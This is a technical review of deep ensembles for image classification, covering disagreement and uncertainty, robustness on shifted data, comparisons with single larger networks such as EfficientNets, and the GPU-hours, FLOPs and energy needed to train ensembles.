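The variance of an ensemble's predictions equals the ensemble's improvement in Brier score over its average member. If a larger network improves on the same images as the ensemble, then disagreement between the small networks also indicates where the larger one would help. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble diversity measures where a larger network would do better.

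They do not report the number of parameters or FLOPs (arithmetic operations) for either system, or which layers of the WideResNet they widened. The equal scores therefore show that one network can replace four, but not that it needs the same number of parameters or FLOPs. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters has 9 × c_in × c_out weights, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels. If every layer is four times as wide as in a ResNet-18, the network has about 16 times as many weights. It is then about four times as large as the whole ensemble and needs about four times as many FLOPs per image. If only the inner channels of each block are wider, each layer has four times as many weights, and the two systems are about the same size.

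### Disagreement on unfamiliar images

Many researchers expected ensembles to have a special advantage on unfamiliar images, because the members' predictions should differ more on those images and a single network gives only one prediction.

To test this, Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measured the uncertainty of a set of class probabilities as

U = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

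which is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble,

U of the ensemble = average U of the members + variance between the members

For example, suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.3. Their individual uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. Adding the variance between their predictions, 0.18, gives 0.48, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

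Variance was higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as earlier studies had found, but the members' own uncertainty was higher too. Abe and colleagues therefore compared shifted and ordinary images on which the members were, on average, equally uncertain. If variance were a separate sign of unfamiliarity, it would still be higher on the shifted images.

At a given level of member uncertainty, the average variance was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images, differing by only about 1% in the main examples. The tests covered ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five networks in each. A few combinations of network and image damage showed a sizeable increase, such as DenseNet-169 networks on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but these followed no consistent pattern across networks or types of damage.

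Abe and colleagues checked the method by applying it to a Gaussian process, a model for which the exact Bayesian answer is easy to calculate. The variance was much higher on unfamiliar data, even at the same level of noise. The method can therefore detect the effect when it exists, at least in a simple one-dimensional problem.

Disagreement between members adds to the ensemble's total uncertainty and lowers confidence on damaged images. However, it rises with the members' own uncertainty, so it adds little information about whether an image is unfamiliar. In principle, a single network could get a similar effect by lowering its confidence more on images where its uncertainty is already high.

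### Effective robustness

An ensemble may do better than one of its members on shifted images only because it is a better classifier in general. Effective robustness is the part of performance on shifted images that performance on ordinary images does not explain. Abe and colleagues took the idea from Taori and colleagues, who plotted many networks' accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on the original one and found that the points lie very close to a line. A method is effectively robust if it lies above that line.

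A rough version of the test needs only two single networks. The WideResNet-18-4 had an accuracy of 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1, and a weaker WideResNet had 92.77% and 84.61%. A straight line through these two points gives 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1 for a classifier as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the ResNet-18 ensemble, which had 86.1%. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks had 84.1%, below the 85.6% that the line gives for it.

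The full test used far more networks and also covered NLL, the Brier score and calibration. Abe and colleagues compared 93 single networks with 274 ensembles on ImageNet and on shifted data from ImageNetV2, a new test set collected like the original. Straight lines relating results on the two test sets explained more than 99% of the variation in error for both groups and at least 98% of the variation in NLL and Brier score. The ensembles, including those that mixed several designs, lay on the same line as the single networks. So did Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods that imitate an ensemble within one network.

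The evidence on calibration is weaker. Abe and colleagues measured calibration by the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, because expected calibration error on the original images was a poor predictor of the same error on shifted ones. Even with this measure, a straight line explained only about a tenth of the variation on ImageNet, because the networks fell into two separate groups. The ensembles overlapped with the single networks, but there was no clear line from which to measure their robustness. Ensembles showed some effective robustness in expected calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two shifted test sets. The appendix gives identical regression figures for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

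On heavily corrupted ImageNet images, single networks deviated further from the line. Ensembles deviated in much the same way, so they had no visible advantage there either.

These findings are compatible with the large advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for ensembles on damaged images. They compared an ensemble mainly with single networks of the same design, which were also worse on undamaged images. When Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that were equally good on undamaged images, most of the advantage disappeared.

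### The same number of parameters

Lobacheva and colleagues asked whether a fixed total number of parameters is better used in one network or several. Using the networks from their power-law experiments, they compared one wide network with ensembles of narrower ones. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so four half-width networks have about as many parameters in total as one full-width network.

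For the same total number of parameters, several networks had a lower calibrated NLL than one on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, over a wide range of totals. This was true even when the total was smaller than that of one network of the usual size (15.3 million parameters for VGG16 and 36.8 million for WideResNet). Lobacheva and colleagues call this the memory split advantage. Several networks were also more accurate than one, but the number of networks that gave the best accuracy was the same as or smaller than the number that gave the lowest NLL. Choosing the number by accuracy alone may therefore give fewer networks than is best for NLL.

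Splitting a fixed number of parameters among several networks makes each one worse, but averaging their predictions offsets some or all of the loss. The gap between a single network's calibrated NLL and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of parameters, so halving the gap takes four times as many parameters. When a network is already large, cutting it to a quarter of its parameters therefore raises NLL only slightly, and averaging four of these smaller networks can lower NLL by more than that.

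Lobacheva and colleagues tuned weight decay and dropout separately for each network size, which makes the comparison fairer to the large networks. If the widest networks were still under-regularised, that could explain part of the ensembles' advantage. Their power-law predictions from six networks of each size usually identified the best number of networks or the next option on the grid, which had almost the same NLL.

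Four standard VGG16 networks took longer to train and run than a single wide network with the same total number of parameters. Training the four one after another took 64 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-100 training images, about 52% longer than the wide network's 42 seconds. Prediction took 19% longer. Graphics processors probably handle a few large layers more efficiently than many small ones. On four processors, however, the standard networks could train at the same time, in 16 seconds per pass.

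### Fewer operations and less training

Ensembles compare most favorably with single networks when those networks are already large. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, counted the FLOPs needed to classify one image. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of eight narrow WideResNets matched the 95% accuracy of one network four times as wide, with about 53% of the FLOPs. The best ensembles usually had two to four members. Beyond that, building the ensemble from the next larger network was a better use of computation than adding more members.

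On ImageNet, they tested EfficientNets, a family of networks designed for high accuracy with few FLOPs. The family ranges from B0, the smallest, to B7, and each step up adds layers, channels and image resolution. Two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer FLOPs. Ensembles of B0, however, were much less accurate than B1 for the computation they needed.

To see the effects of overfitting, Kondratyuk and colleagues left out the strong data augmentation that EfficientNets normally use. That may have put the larger networks at a disadvantage. Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, kept each network family's original training procedure and found the same pattern. They also recorded training time in days on TPUv3, a Google processor for neural networks.

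| | ImageNet accuracy | Billions of FLOPs per image | Training cost (TPUv3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.1% | 0.39 | 9 |
| B1 | 79.1% | 0.69 | 12 |
| B3 | 81.3% | 1.8 | 24 |
| B4 | 82.5% | 4.4 | 32 |
| B5 | 83.3% | 10.3 | 48 |
| B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 128 |
| B7 | 84.1% | 37 | 160 |
| One B3 and two B4s | 83.6% | 10.6 | 88 |
| Two B5s | 84.1% | 20.5 | 96 |
| Three B5s | 84.3% | 30.8 | 144 |

Two B5 networks match the accuracy of one B7 with 45% fewer FLOPs per image and 40% less training. Three B5 networks are slightly more accurate than B7 and still need fewer FLOPs per image and less training.

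The same table shows why a single larger network is more efficient than an ensemble at the small end. Moving from B0 to B1 adds two percentage points of accuracy for 77% more FLOPs, whereas adding a second B0 would require 100% more. Moving from B6 to B7 nearly doubles the FLOPs for only 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in other families, with ensembles more efficient than the largest ResNets but single networks more efficient among MobileNetV2s, which are designed for phones.

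They suggest an explanation based on bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many training runs, and variance is the error that changes from one run to the next. Small networks are too simple for the task, so most of their error is bias, which averaging cannot remove. In large networks, more of the error is variance, and averaging reduces it.

The training figures may not be fully comparable, because B0 to B5 trained on 32 processor cores and B6 and B7 on 128, which may have been less efficient. B7 needs 3.6 times as many FLOPs per image as B5 and 3.3 times as much training, so the difference in cores probably matters little there. B6 needs only 1.9 times as many FLOPs per image as B5 but 2.7 times as much training, so the saving from replacing B6 with the mixed ensemble is less certain.

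A deep ensemble takes the arithmetic mean of its networks' predicted probabilities. Kondratyuk and colleagues instead took the geometric mean. Wang and colleagues mainly averaged the logits, but they reached the same conclusions when they averaged probabilities.

A larger gap is that both studies compared accuracy, not log-likelihood or calibration. Wang and colleagues noticed that their networks were slightly underconfident, possibly because they trained them with label smoothing. Averaging could increase this underconfidence, so two B5s might match B7 in accuracy but be less well calibrated before temperature scaling.

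Computation per image can fall much further if easy images do not go through every network. A cascade runs one network first and adds the others only when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues built one from a B3 and three B5s that reached 84.2% accuracy with an average of 6.9 billion FLOPs per image, less than a fifth of B7's 37 billion. About 67% of the images went through only the B3, and 5.5% went through all four networks. According to the table, though, training those four networks takes 168 TPUv3 days, slightly more than training B7. The images that go through only the B3 also get no benefit from averaging, because their probabilities come from a single network.

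### Networks that fit their training images perfectly

Theory offers reasons to expect a smaller benefit from ensembling modern networks than from older methods such as decision trees. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, related the benefit to how often members disagree. They studied majority voting, in which each network votes for one class, and used two ratios:

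improvement rate = (members' average error − ensemble's error) / members' average error

disagreement–error ratio = share of images on which two members disagree / members' average error

They proved that, under a condition called competence, voting cannot have a higher error than the average member, and the improvement rate cannot exceed the disagreement–error ratio. Competence requires that images misclassified by somewhat fewer than half the members are at least as common as images misclassified by somewhat more than half. This condition held in all the real ensembles they checked.

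The guarantee applies to voting but not to averaging probabilities. In the earlier example of three networks, two always gave the correct class a probability of 0.55 and the third gave it 0.1. These networks satisfy the competence condition, and voting classifies every image correctly, but averaging their probabilities misclassifies every image.

The upper limit is also loose. If networks with an error of 5% disagree on 4% of images, the disagreement–error ratio is 0.8, so voting could remove up to 80% of the errors. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ashukha and colleagues, averaging five networks removed 15% to 23% of the errors. The measured relationship is more informative, because in six of eight settings the improvement rate rose almost linearly with the ratio, with a correlation of at least 0.96.

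Theisen and colleagues then trained ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. When the networks could classify every training image correctly, the disagreement–error ratio fell, often sharply, and the ensembles improved much less on their members. Random forests behave differently because a decision tree stops growing once it fits its training data. Raising the limit on tree size beyond that point changes nothing, so the benefit of ensembling stays constant.

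This is compatible with the finding that ensembles are most worthwhile among large networks, because the two results use different comparisons. Theisen and colleagues compared an ensemble with its own members, while Wang and colleagues compared it with a larger network. Adding a second B5 raises accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, but replacing B5 with B6, which takes slightly less computation per image than two B5s, raises it by only 0.4.

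Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, compared ensembles with larger models directly, using a simplified kind of network. A random-feature model has a random first layer that stays fixed, and training adjusts only the weights of the last layer:

h(x) = (1/√D) × Σ_i θ_i φ(ω_i, x)

Here φ(ω_i, x) is the output of random feature i for the input x, θ_i is its trained weight, and D is the number of features. The model is overparameterized if it has more features than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly. The analysis uses the one with the smallest weights, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero.

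Under mild assumptions about the features, Dern and colleagues proved that an infinitely large ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. At finite sizes, an ensemble of M models with D features each has the same average prediction, over random choices of features, as a single model with M × D features. The two can therefore differ only in how much their predictions vary around that average. Averaging M independent models divides the variance by M. A single model's variance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so giving it M times as many features also divides the variance by about M. The ensemble and the larger model should therefore have nearly the same error.

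The equivalence is exact only without regularisation. With a small penalty on large weights, the difference between the two infinite systems grows at most in proportion to the penalty.

The theory also gives disagreement a definite meaning. Since the average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model, the variance between members is the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that model's:

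Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²]

It measures how much the prediction would change with a larger model. Abe and colleagues inferred the same from their image-by-image comparison. It matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty if the features are Gaussian, but not in general. In numerical tests with ReLU features, a common type in neural networks, the two could differ considerably.

Image classifiers learn the features in their early layers and turn their outputs into probabilities with a softmax, and the theorem covers neither step. Dern and colleagues also tested small ordinary neural networks on 12,000 examples of California house prices, and found that ensembles had nearly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. But Lobacheva and colleagues found that several networks consistently did better than one larger network on photographs, which this theory does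 not predict.

A single network can also be redesigned rather than enlarged. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes MoDEX, one network that combines the outputs of several experts, each specialising in a class. Trained on CIFAR-10, MoDEX was 92.46% accurate, compared with 92.55% for an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble was slightly better at identifying its own mistakes, but MoDEX was better at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, scoring 91.6 against 84.8. The two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100 photographs. The comparison did not match training compute, and it provides little evidence about the quality of the class probabilities.

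### Agreement and remaining disputes

Both sides accept that an ensemble improves on its members and that some larger network can equal it. Abe and colleagues call ensembling a dependable "black box" way to improve a network, and acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Someone with a working ResNet-18 can train three more copies with the same code, while a good larger network may need a new design and new settings. Abe and colleagues say the choice depends on practical considerations such as limits on parameters or FLOPs, and cite Lobacheva and Kondratyuk on this point.

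Researchers still differ on what disagreement between ensemble members means. The leading explanation in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* is that members find different solutions. This explains why an ensemble beats its members, but not why it would beat a larger network. The dispute matters in practice because some systems use disagreement between members to select which images people should label next, assuming it shows where more data would help. If it mainly shows where a larger network would help, those systems may select the wrong images. Abe and colleagues and Dern and colleagues both advise caution in such uses.

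It is also unclear whether an ensemble or a single larger network gives better probabilities for the same training compute. Lobacheva and colleagues compared calibrated NLL at equal size, but only on ordinary CIFAR images. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compared training compute only at equal accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tested a network with twice as many filters, but did not match its performance on undamaged images to the ensemble's. A decisive experiment would train an ensemble and a single network on ImageNet with the same compute, fit a temperature to each, and compare their NLL on both ordinary and damaged images.

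Anyone running such an experiment would also have to choose between pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), practitioners now commonly adapt a large pretrained network, and training or running several of these can take too much computation. Deep ensembles are therefore often limited to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch, and the comparisons by Lobacheva, Kondratyuk and their colleagues apply most directly to those.

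## How much computation does training a deep ensemble take?

Training a deep ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation as training one. Training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with NVIDIA's tuned code takes 8.75 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so an ensemble of five takes about 44 GPU-hours and an ensemble of ten about 88. Faster recipes reach the same accuracy in roughly half the time, and a small CIFAR-10 network can train in seconds. Researchers need many more runs than users because they repeat their experiments, but they can reuse stored networks.

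### What grows with the number of networks

The members of a deep ensemble share no weights, so training, storage and prediction requirements all grow in proportion to the number of members. *Deep Ensembling with No Overhead for either Training or Testing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training four WideResNet-28-10s (28 layers, ten times the usual width) takes 4.00 times the FLOPs of training one. Measured prediction times also grow almost in proportion. In *Boosting Deep Ensembles with Learning Rate Tuning* (Jin and Wu, 2024), classifying the CIFAR-10 test images took 2.26 seconds with one such network and 34.28 seconds with sixteen, about 15 times as long. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), a procedure that classifies many noisy copies of each image took 4.12 hours with one 110-layer residual network and 41.2 hours with ten.

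Storage is seldom a problem. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each, so an ensemble of ten takes up about a gigabyte.

A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic per image as a prediction, because it also computes how to adjust the weights. Ninety passes through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images therefore take as much arithmetic as about 350 million predictions. If a service classifies more images than that, prediction takes more computation than training did, whatever the size of the ensemble.

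The search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, usually doesn't grow with M, because every member reuses the settings found for one network. If the search takes S training runs, the totals are

runs for one network = S + 1

runs for an ensemble = S + M

If the search for good settings takes 16 runs, training one network takes 17 runs in total and training an ensemble of five takes 21, or 24% more. Someone who copies the settings from a published recipe needs no search, so the ensemble takes five times as much computation as one network. Tuning the ensemble as a whole, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt did, takes more computation because each trial requires training M networks.

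With one processor per network, a deep ensemble can be trained in the same elapsed time as a single network. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) describes deep ensembles as "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason. Training one network per processor is also slightly more efficient than spreading each network over all of them. According to NVIDIA, eight A100s working together train a ResNet-50 in 1.14 hours, so training eight networks in turn would take 9.1 hours. Training them side by side, one on each A100, would take 8.75 hours.

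### GPU-hours and FLOPs for standard networks

The table gives the GPU-hours for one network and the corresponding totals for ensembles. An epoch is one pass through the training images. The ResNet-50 times come from NVIDIA and the WideResNet time from Jin and Wu.

| Training run | Processor | One network | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90 epochs | A100, mixed precision | 8.75 | 44 | 88 |
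| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90 epochs | V100, mixed precision | 24.2 | 121 | 242 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90 epochs | V100, full precision | 84.5 | 423 | 845 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | A100 | 5.5 | 27 | 55 |

Mixed precision does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. On the V100, the A100's predecessor, it cut training time by 71%, and accuracy stayed at about 77%.

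The WideResNet time is an average over 16 runs. It is probably about twice what ordinary training would take, because Jin and Wu used ASAM, an optimiser that computes the gradient twice at every step.

Counting operations gives a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. Liu and colleagues give 3.6 × 10^17 FLOPs for training one WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR. For ResNet-50, one can estimate the total from the figure of 4.09 billion operations per prediction in *Fully Dynamic Inference with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). That figure follows the common convention of counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Counting them separately, and allowing three times as much arithmetic for training, gives

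2 × 4.09 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.28 × 10^6 images × 90 epochs ≈ 2.8 × 10^18 FLOPs

Training five ResNet-50s therefore takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, and training ten takes 2.8 × 10^19. Training five WideResNets on CIFAR takes 1.8 × 10^18, less than training a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Liu and colleagues also list the gains from the fourfold computation, using results from an earlier study by Havasi and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, using four WideResNets instead of one lowered the NLL from 0.159 to 0.114 on undamaged images and from 1.050 to 0.810 on damaged ones. Accuracy on undamaged images rose from 96.0% to 96.6%.

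Training often takes much longer than NVIDIA reports. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), training a ResNet-50 took about ten days on one GPU, 27 times as long as NVIDIA's run on an A100. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 20 epochs took 15 hours on an L40S, a newer GPU than the A100. That is 45 minutes per epoch, compared with less than six minutes for NVIDIA's code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 runs typically take 6 to 12 hours each on an A100.

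*Temperon* (2026) reports that the same optimiser took anywhere from 14.3 to 21.9 seconds per epoch on one workstation, depending only on when the job ran, so ratios between times from different papers are rough. NVIDIA's figure does look realistic for well-tuned code, since *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of hardware performance, predicts about 4,700 images per second for each A100. At that rate, 90 epochs would take 6.8 hours. The model assumes that ResNet-50 uses only 19% of the processor's capacity, because its convolutions are too small and images arrive too slowly to keep the processor busy.

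### Faster training recipes

Slow data loading explains many of the long training times. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) timed the standard PyTorch software on a machine with eight A100s. Reading all of ImageNet from memory took 75 seconds. With decoding, cropping and flipping, the time rose to 1,200 seconds. Adding training made little difference, so the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for data. At that speed, 90 epochs would take 30 hours on the eight GPUs, or 240 GPU-hours per network.

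Their FFCV system keeps the images in a single file arranged for fast reading. It compiles the processing steps into machine code and prepares the next images while the GPUs work on the current ones. Leclerc and colleagues also used a faster training recipe, which starts with images 160 pixels wide and moves to 192 pixels for the last quarter of training. The next table uses the ResNet-50 timings from the project's web page, *Fast Forward Computer Vision*.

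| Epochs | Accuracy | Minutes on eight A100s | GPU-hours, one network | GPU-hours, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73.8% | 14.9 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 24 | 75.6% | 21.7 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 40 | 77.2% | 35.6 | 4.7 | 24 |
| 88 | 78.4% | 77.2 | 10.3 | 51 |

FFCV is far faster than the standard software, but no faster per epoch than NVIDIA's own code. It uses 46% fewer GPU-hours than NVIDIA's code because its training recipe reaches 77.2% accuracy in 40 epochs instead of 90. Part of that accuracy comes from averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image, which adds computation at prediction time.

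Another recipe, from Databricks, reaches 75.9% in 23.8 minutes on the same hardware, or 3.2 GPU-hours per network. NVIDIA's entry in MLPerf, an industry speed contest, took 28.7 minutes. Leclerc and colleagues also used FFCV to train eight ResNet-18s at once on one machine, each on its own GPU, without slowing any of them down.

The savings on CIFAR-10 are much larger. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gives recipes for three levels of accuracy, all timed on one A100.

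| Accuracy | One network | Ten networks | FLOPs, one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.0% | 3.29 seconds | 33 seconds | 3.6 × 10^14 |
| 95.0% | 10.4 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 96.1% | 46.3 seconds | 7.7 minutes | 7.2 × 10^15 |

Jordan started from a small convolutional network that took 18.3 seconds to reach 94%. The most effective change, calculating the first layer's filters directly from small patches of the training images, cut the time to 8.0 seconds. Better starting weights for the other layers and changes to the optimiser cut it to 4.6 seconds. Jordan also alternated between each training image and its mirror image, so that every two epochs include both versions. Most recipes mirror images at random, so an image often appears the same way round for several epochs in a row. Compiling the code saved the last half-second. Compilation can take several minutes, so it only saves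 time overall when training many networks, as in a large ensemble study.

Training one WideResNet-28-10, which has an accuracy of 96.0%, takes as much computation as training fifty of Jordan's most accurate networks. The comparison slightly favors Jordan's small networks, because each averages its predictions over six shifted or mirrored copies of the test image. Without this averaging, their accuracy is 95.6%.

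### Do quickly trained networks make good members?

Neither Jordan nor Leclerc and colleagues report results for ensembles of their networks, so the evidence is indirect.

Jordan trained 10,000 networks with the 94% recipe. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, but Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. The networks were therefore about equally good and differed mainly in which test images they got wrong. If a network's mistakes on different images are otherwise unrelated, the spread in test accuracy implies that exactly one of any two networks is right on about 3% of images, compared with an error rate of 6%. Without averaging over altered copies of the images, the figure is about 5%, with an error rate of 6.7%. Quickly trained networks thus seem to differ enough for an ensemble to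 help, though averaging over altered copies probably already provides some of the benefit.

Jordan's recipes use strong label smoothing, which lowers the networks' confidence, and averaging the networks would lower it further. Anyone using them in an ensemble should therefore fit a temperature after averaging to correct its calibration. Averaging over altered copies also raised Jordan's measure of calibration error from 0.031 to 0.053. Training for twice as long lowered the error to 0.023 without altered copies and 0.043 with them.

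The shortest recipes also reduce accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained for 16 epochs with FFCV is 4.6 percentage points less accurate than one trained for 88. That loss matters because Abe and colleagues found that better members improve an ensemble more than greater variety does. The 40-epoch recipe looks safer for an ensemble because it matches the accuracy of ordinary training.

### Why researchers pay more than users

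A user needs to train only one ensemble, but a researcher must train several to show that a result doesn't depend on a lucky set of random starts. Training a five-network ensemble five times takes 25 training runs. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, those runs take 219 GPU-hours with NVIDIA's code on an A100, or 2,113 on a V100 at full precision. Five repeats of a ten-network ensemble take twice as many GPU-hours.

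The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. Jordan calculates that confirming an accuracy gain of 0.02 percentage points on CIFAR-10 takes about 133 runs of a single network. Those runs take 11.1 GPU-hours with a standard ResNet-18 and 7.3 minutes with the fastest recipe. If each repeat were an ensemble of five, 133 repeats would take 665 runs, but ensembles vary less than single networks, so they might need fewer repeats. The gain from ensembling is much larger than the variation between runs, so detecting it takes far fewer repeats.

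Some totals from published studies show the scale:

- **Deep ensembles and larger networks.** In their 2022 comparison, Abe and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 at about 3 hours each and 15 on ImageNet at about 48 hours each. With the analysis, the total was about 878 hours.
- **Rewarding diversity.** The later experiments by Abe and colleagues took about 1,950 hours, including 700 on machines with four V100s each.
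- **Searching for members.** *Neural Ensemble Search* chose its ensembles from 400 small CIFAR networks, which took 267 GPU-hours to train.
- **The largest benchmark.** Ashukha and colleagues trained 1,074 networks. At NVIDIA's speeds, the 50 ImageNet networks alone would take 438 GPU-hours on an A100 or 4,225 on a V100 at full precision.

Faster training has let researchers in other areas train much larger collections of networks. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) used FFCV to train 7,540 networks, each on half of the ImageNet classes. Each network took about 30 minutes on a V100, for a total of about 3,800 GPU-hours. Training 50 ordinary ResNet-50s on the same processor at full precision would take more GPU-hours than that.

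Reusing networks reduces the number of training runs. Testing every ensemble size from one to ten takes 55 runs if each ensemble uses new networks, but only 10 if the larger ensembles include the members of the smaller ones. The pools of 128 networks that Ashukha and colleagues trained can each supply 25 separate ensembles of five or 12 of ten. Allowing ensembles to overlap gives many more of them, but their results are then not independent, and the spread of those results understates the true variation.

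Other researchers can reuse the results too. Ovadia and colleagues released their networks' predictions, and Ashukha and colleagues released their code and all the scores they computed. Stored predictions are often enough, because researchers can average them and fit a temperature with no training and very little computation. One network's probabilities take up about 200 megabytes for the 50,000 ImageNet test images and less than one megabyte for the CIFAR-10 test images. Testing the networks on new images requires the stored weights but no further training.

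If ten groups use the same 50 networks, the training averages five runs per group. However, any peculiarity of those 50 networks can affect all ten groups' results, and a study of a new training recipe still needs new runs.

### What else the same computation could buy

An alternative to training more networks is to train a single network for longer. In NVIDIA's tests, training ResNet-50 for 250 epochs instead of 90 raised its accuracy from 77.2% to 78.5%, though some of that gain may come from mixup, which only the longer runs used. The longer training takes 2.8 times as much computation, almost as much as training three networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gained 2.5 percentage points by averaging three Inception networks, so the ensemble appears to be the better choice, although Inception and ResNet-50 have different designs.

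The answer changes if the ensemble's members have to be undertrained. FFCV's timings allow three ways to use about 10 GPU-hours:

| Use of about 10 GPU-hours | Accuracy of each network | Gain needed to match one long run |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 88 epochs | 78.4% | – |
| Two networks, 40 epochs each | 77.2% | 1.2 points |
| Five networks, 16 epochs each | 73.8% | 4.6 points |

Two Inception networks together were 1.7 points more accurate than one, and five were 3.1 points more accurate. If ensembling helps ResNet-50s about as much, two trained for moderately long runs would be slightly more accurate than one trained for a long run, while five trained for short runs would be less accurate. The ensembles might still have a better NLL, which these comparisons don't cover.

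For small networks, a larger design trained for longer soon becomes more accurate than an ensemble as the amount of computation grows. Jordan's 95% recipe takes about as much computation as training four of the 94% networks and makes 17% fewer errors than one of them. Ashukha and colleagues found that averaging five networks removed 15% to 23% of the errors on CIFAR-10, so the two options are probably close at that level of computation. The 96% recipe takes as much computation as twenty of the 94% networks and makes 34% fewer errors than one of them, while even ensembles of a hundred networks removed at most 26% in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments. Training for more epochs isn't enough by itself, since the 94% network reached only 94.9% accuracy when Jordan trained it eight times as long.

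Jin and Wu directly measured another option, wider tuning. They trained 16 networks for each task, each with a different learning-rate schedule, and compared the best single network with ensembles built from the same 16. They used held-out images to select the ensemble members in the last column. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and ResNeXt50 is a variant of ResNet-50.

| Task | GPU-hours for 16 runs | Best network | All 16 averaged | Selected members |
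|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 88 | 97.34% | 97.25% | 97.49% (4 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 92 | 83.58% | 85.23% | 85.32% (11 networks) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt50 | 298 | 72.41% | 73.61% | 74.32% (7 networks) |

On the two harder tasks, averaging all 16 networks improved accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over using only the best one, with no extra training. On CIFAR-10, the full ensemble made nine more mistakes than the best network on 10,000 images, too few to matter. Some networks in that ensemble had poor schedules, and the weakest was 95.86% accurate. A standard deep ensemble would train every network with the best schedule, which requires more training runs after the search. Jin and Wu did not test such an ensemble at equal computation, and they compared accuracy rather than log-likelihood.

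## How much energy and carbon does that training cost?

Training five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with well-tuned code takes about 26 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, and training ten takes about 51. Training five networks emits about 8.5 kg of CO2 equivalent on the Texas grid, 0.5 kg on a very clean grid, and about 24 kg on a coal-heavy one. These figures are estimates, because nobody appears to have published direct energy measurements of deep ensembles on CIFAR or ImageNet.

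### The formula

The usual estimate multiplies five numbers:

emissions = processors × average power × hours × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) used this calculation for several large language models. With power in kilowatts and carbon intensity in kilograms per kWh, the result is in kilograms of CO2 equivalent, which counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect.

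Training an ensemble of M networks takes M times as many GPU-hours (processors multiplied by hours) as training one network. The other terms in the emissions calculation don't depend on M, so emissions also grow in proportion to M.

Average power should cover the processor and its share of the rest of the server. Many estimates instead use the manufacturer's rated power, which is usually higher than what the rated equipment draws. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found that a server rated at 10.2 kW never drew more than 8.4 kW. Counting only the graphics processor (GPU) makes the estimate too low. In a test reported in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022), the GPU drew 187 watts, and the server's two CPUs and memory drew another 65 watts.

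Data-centre overhead includes the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion. The standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. According to Patterson and colleagues, the US average was 1.59 in 2020, compared with 1.11 at a Google data centre in Iowa.

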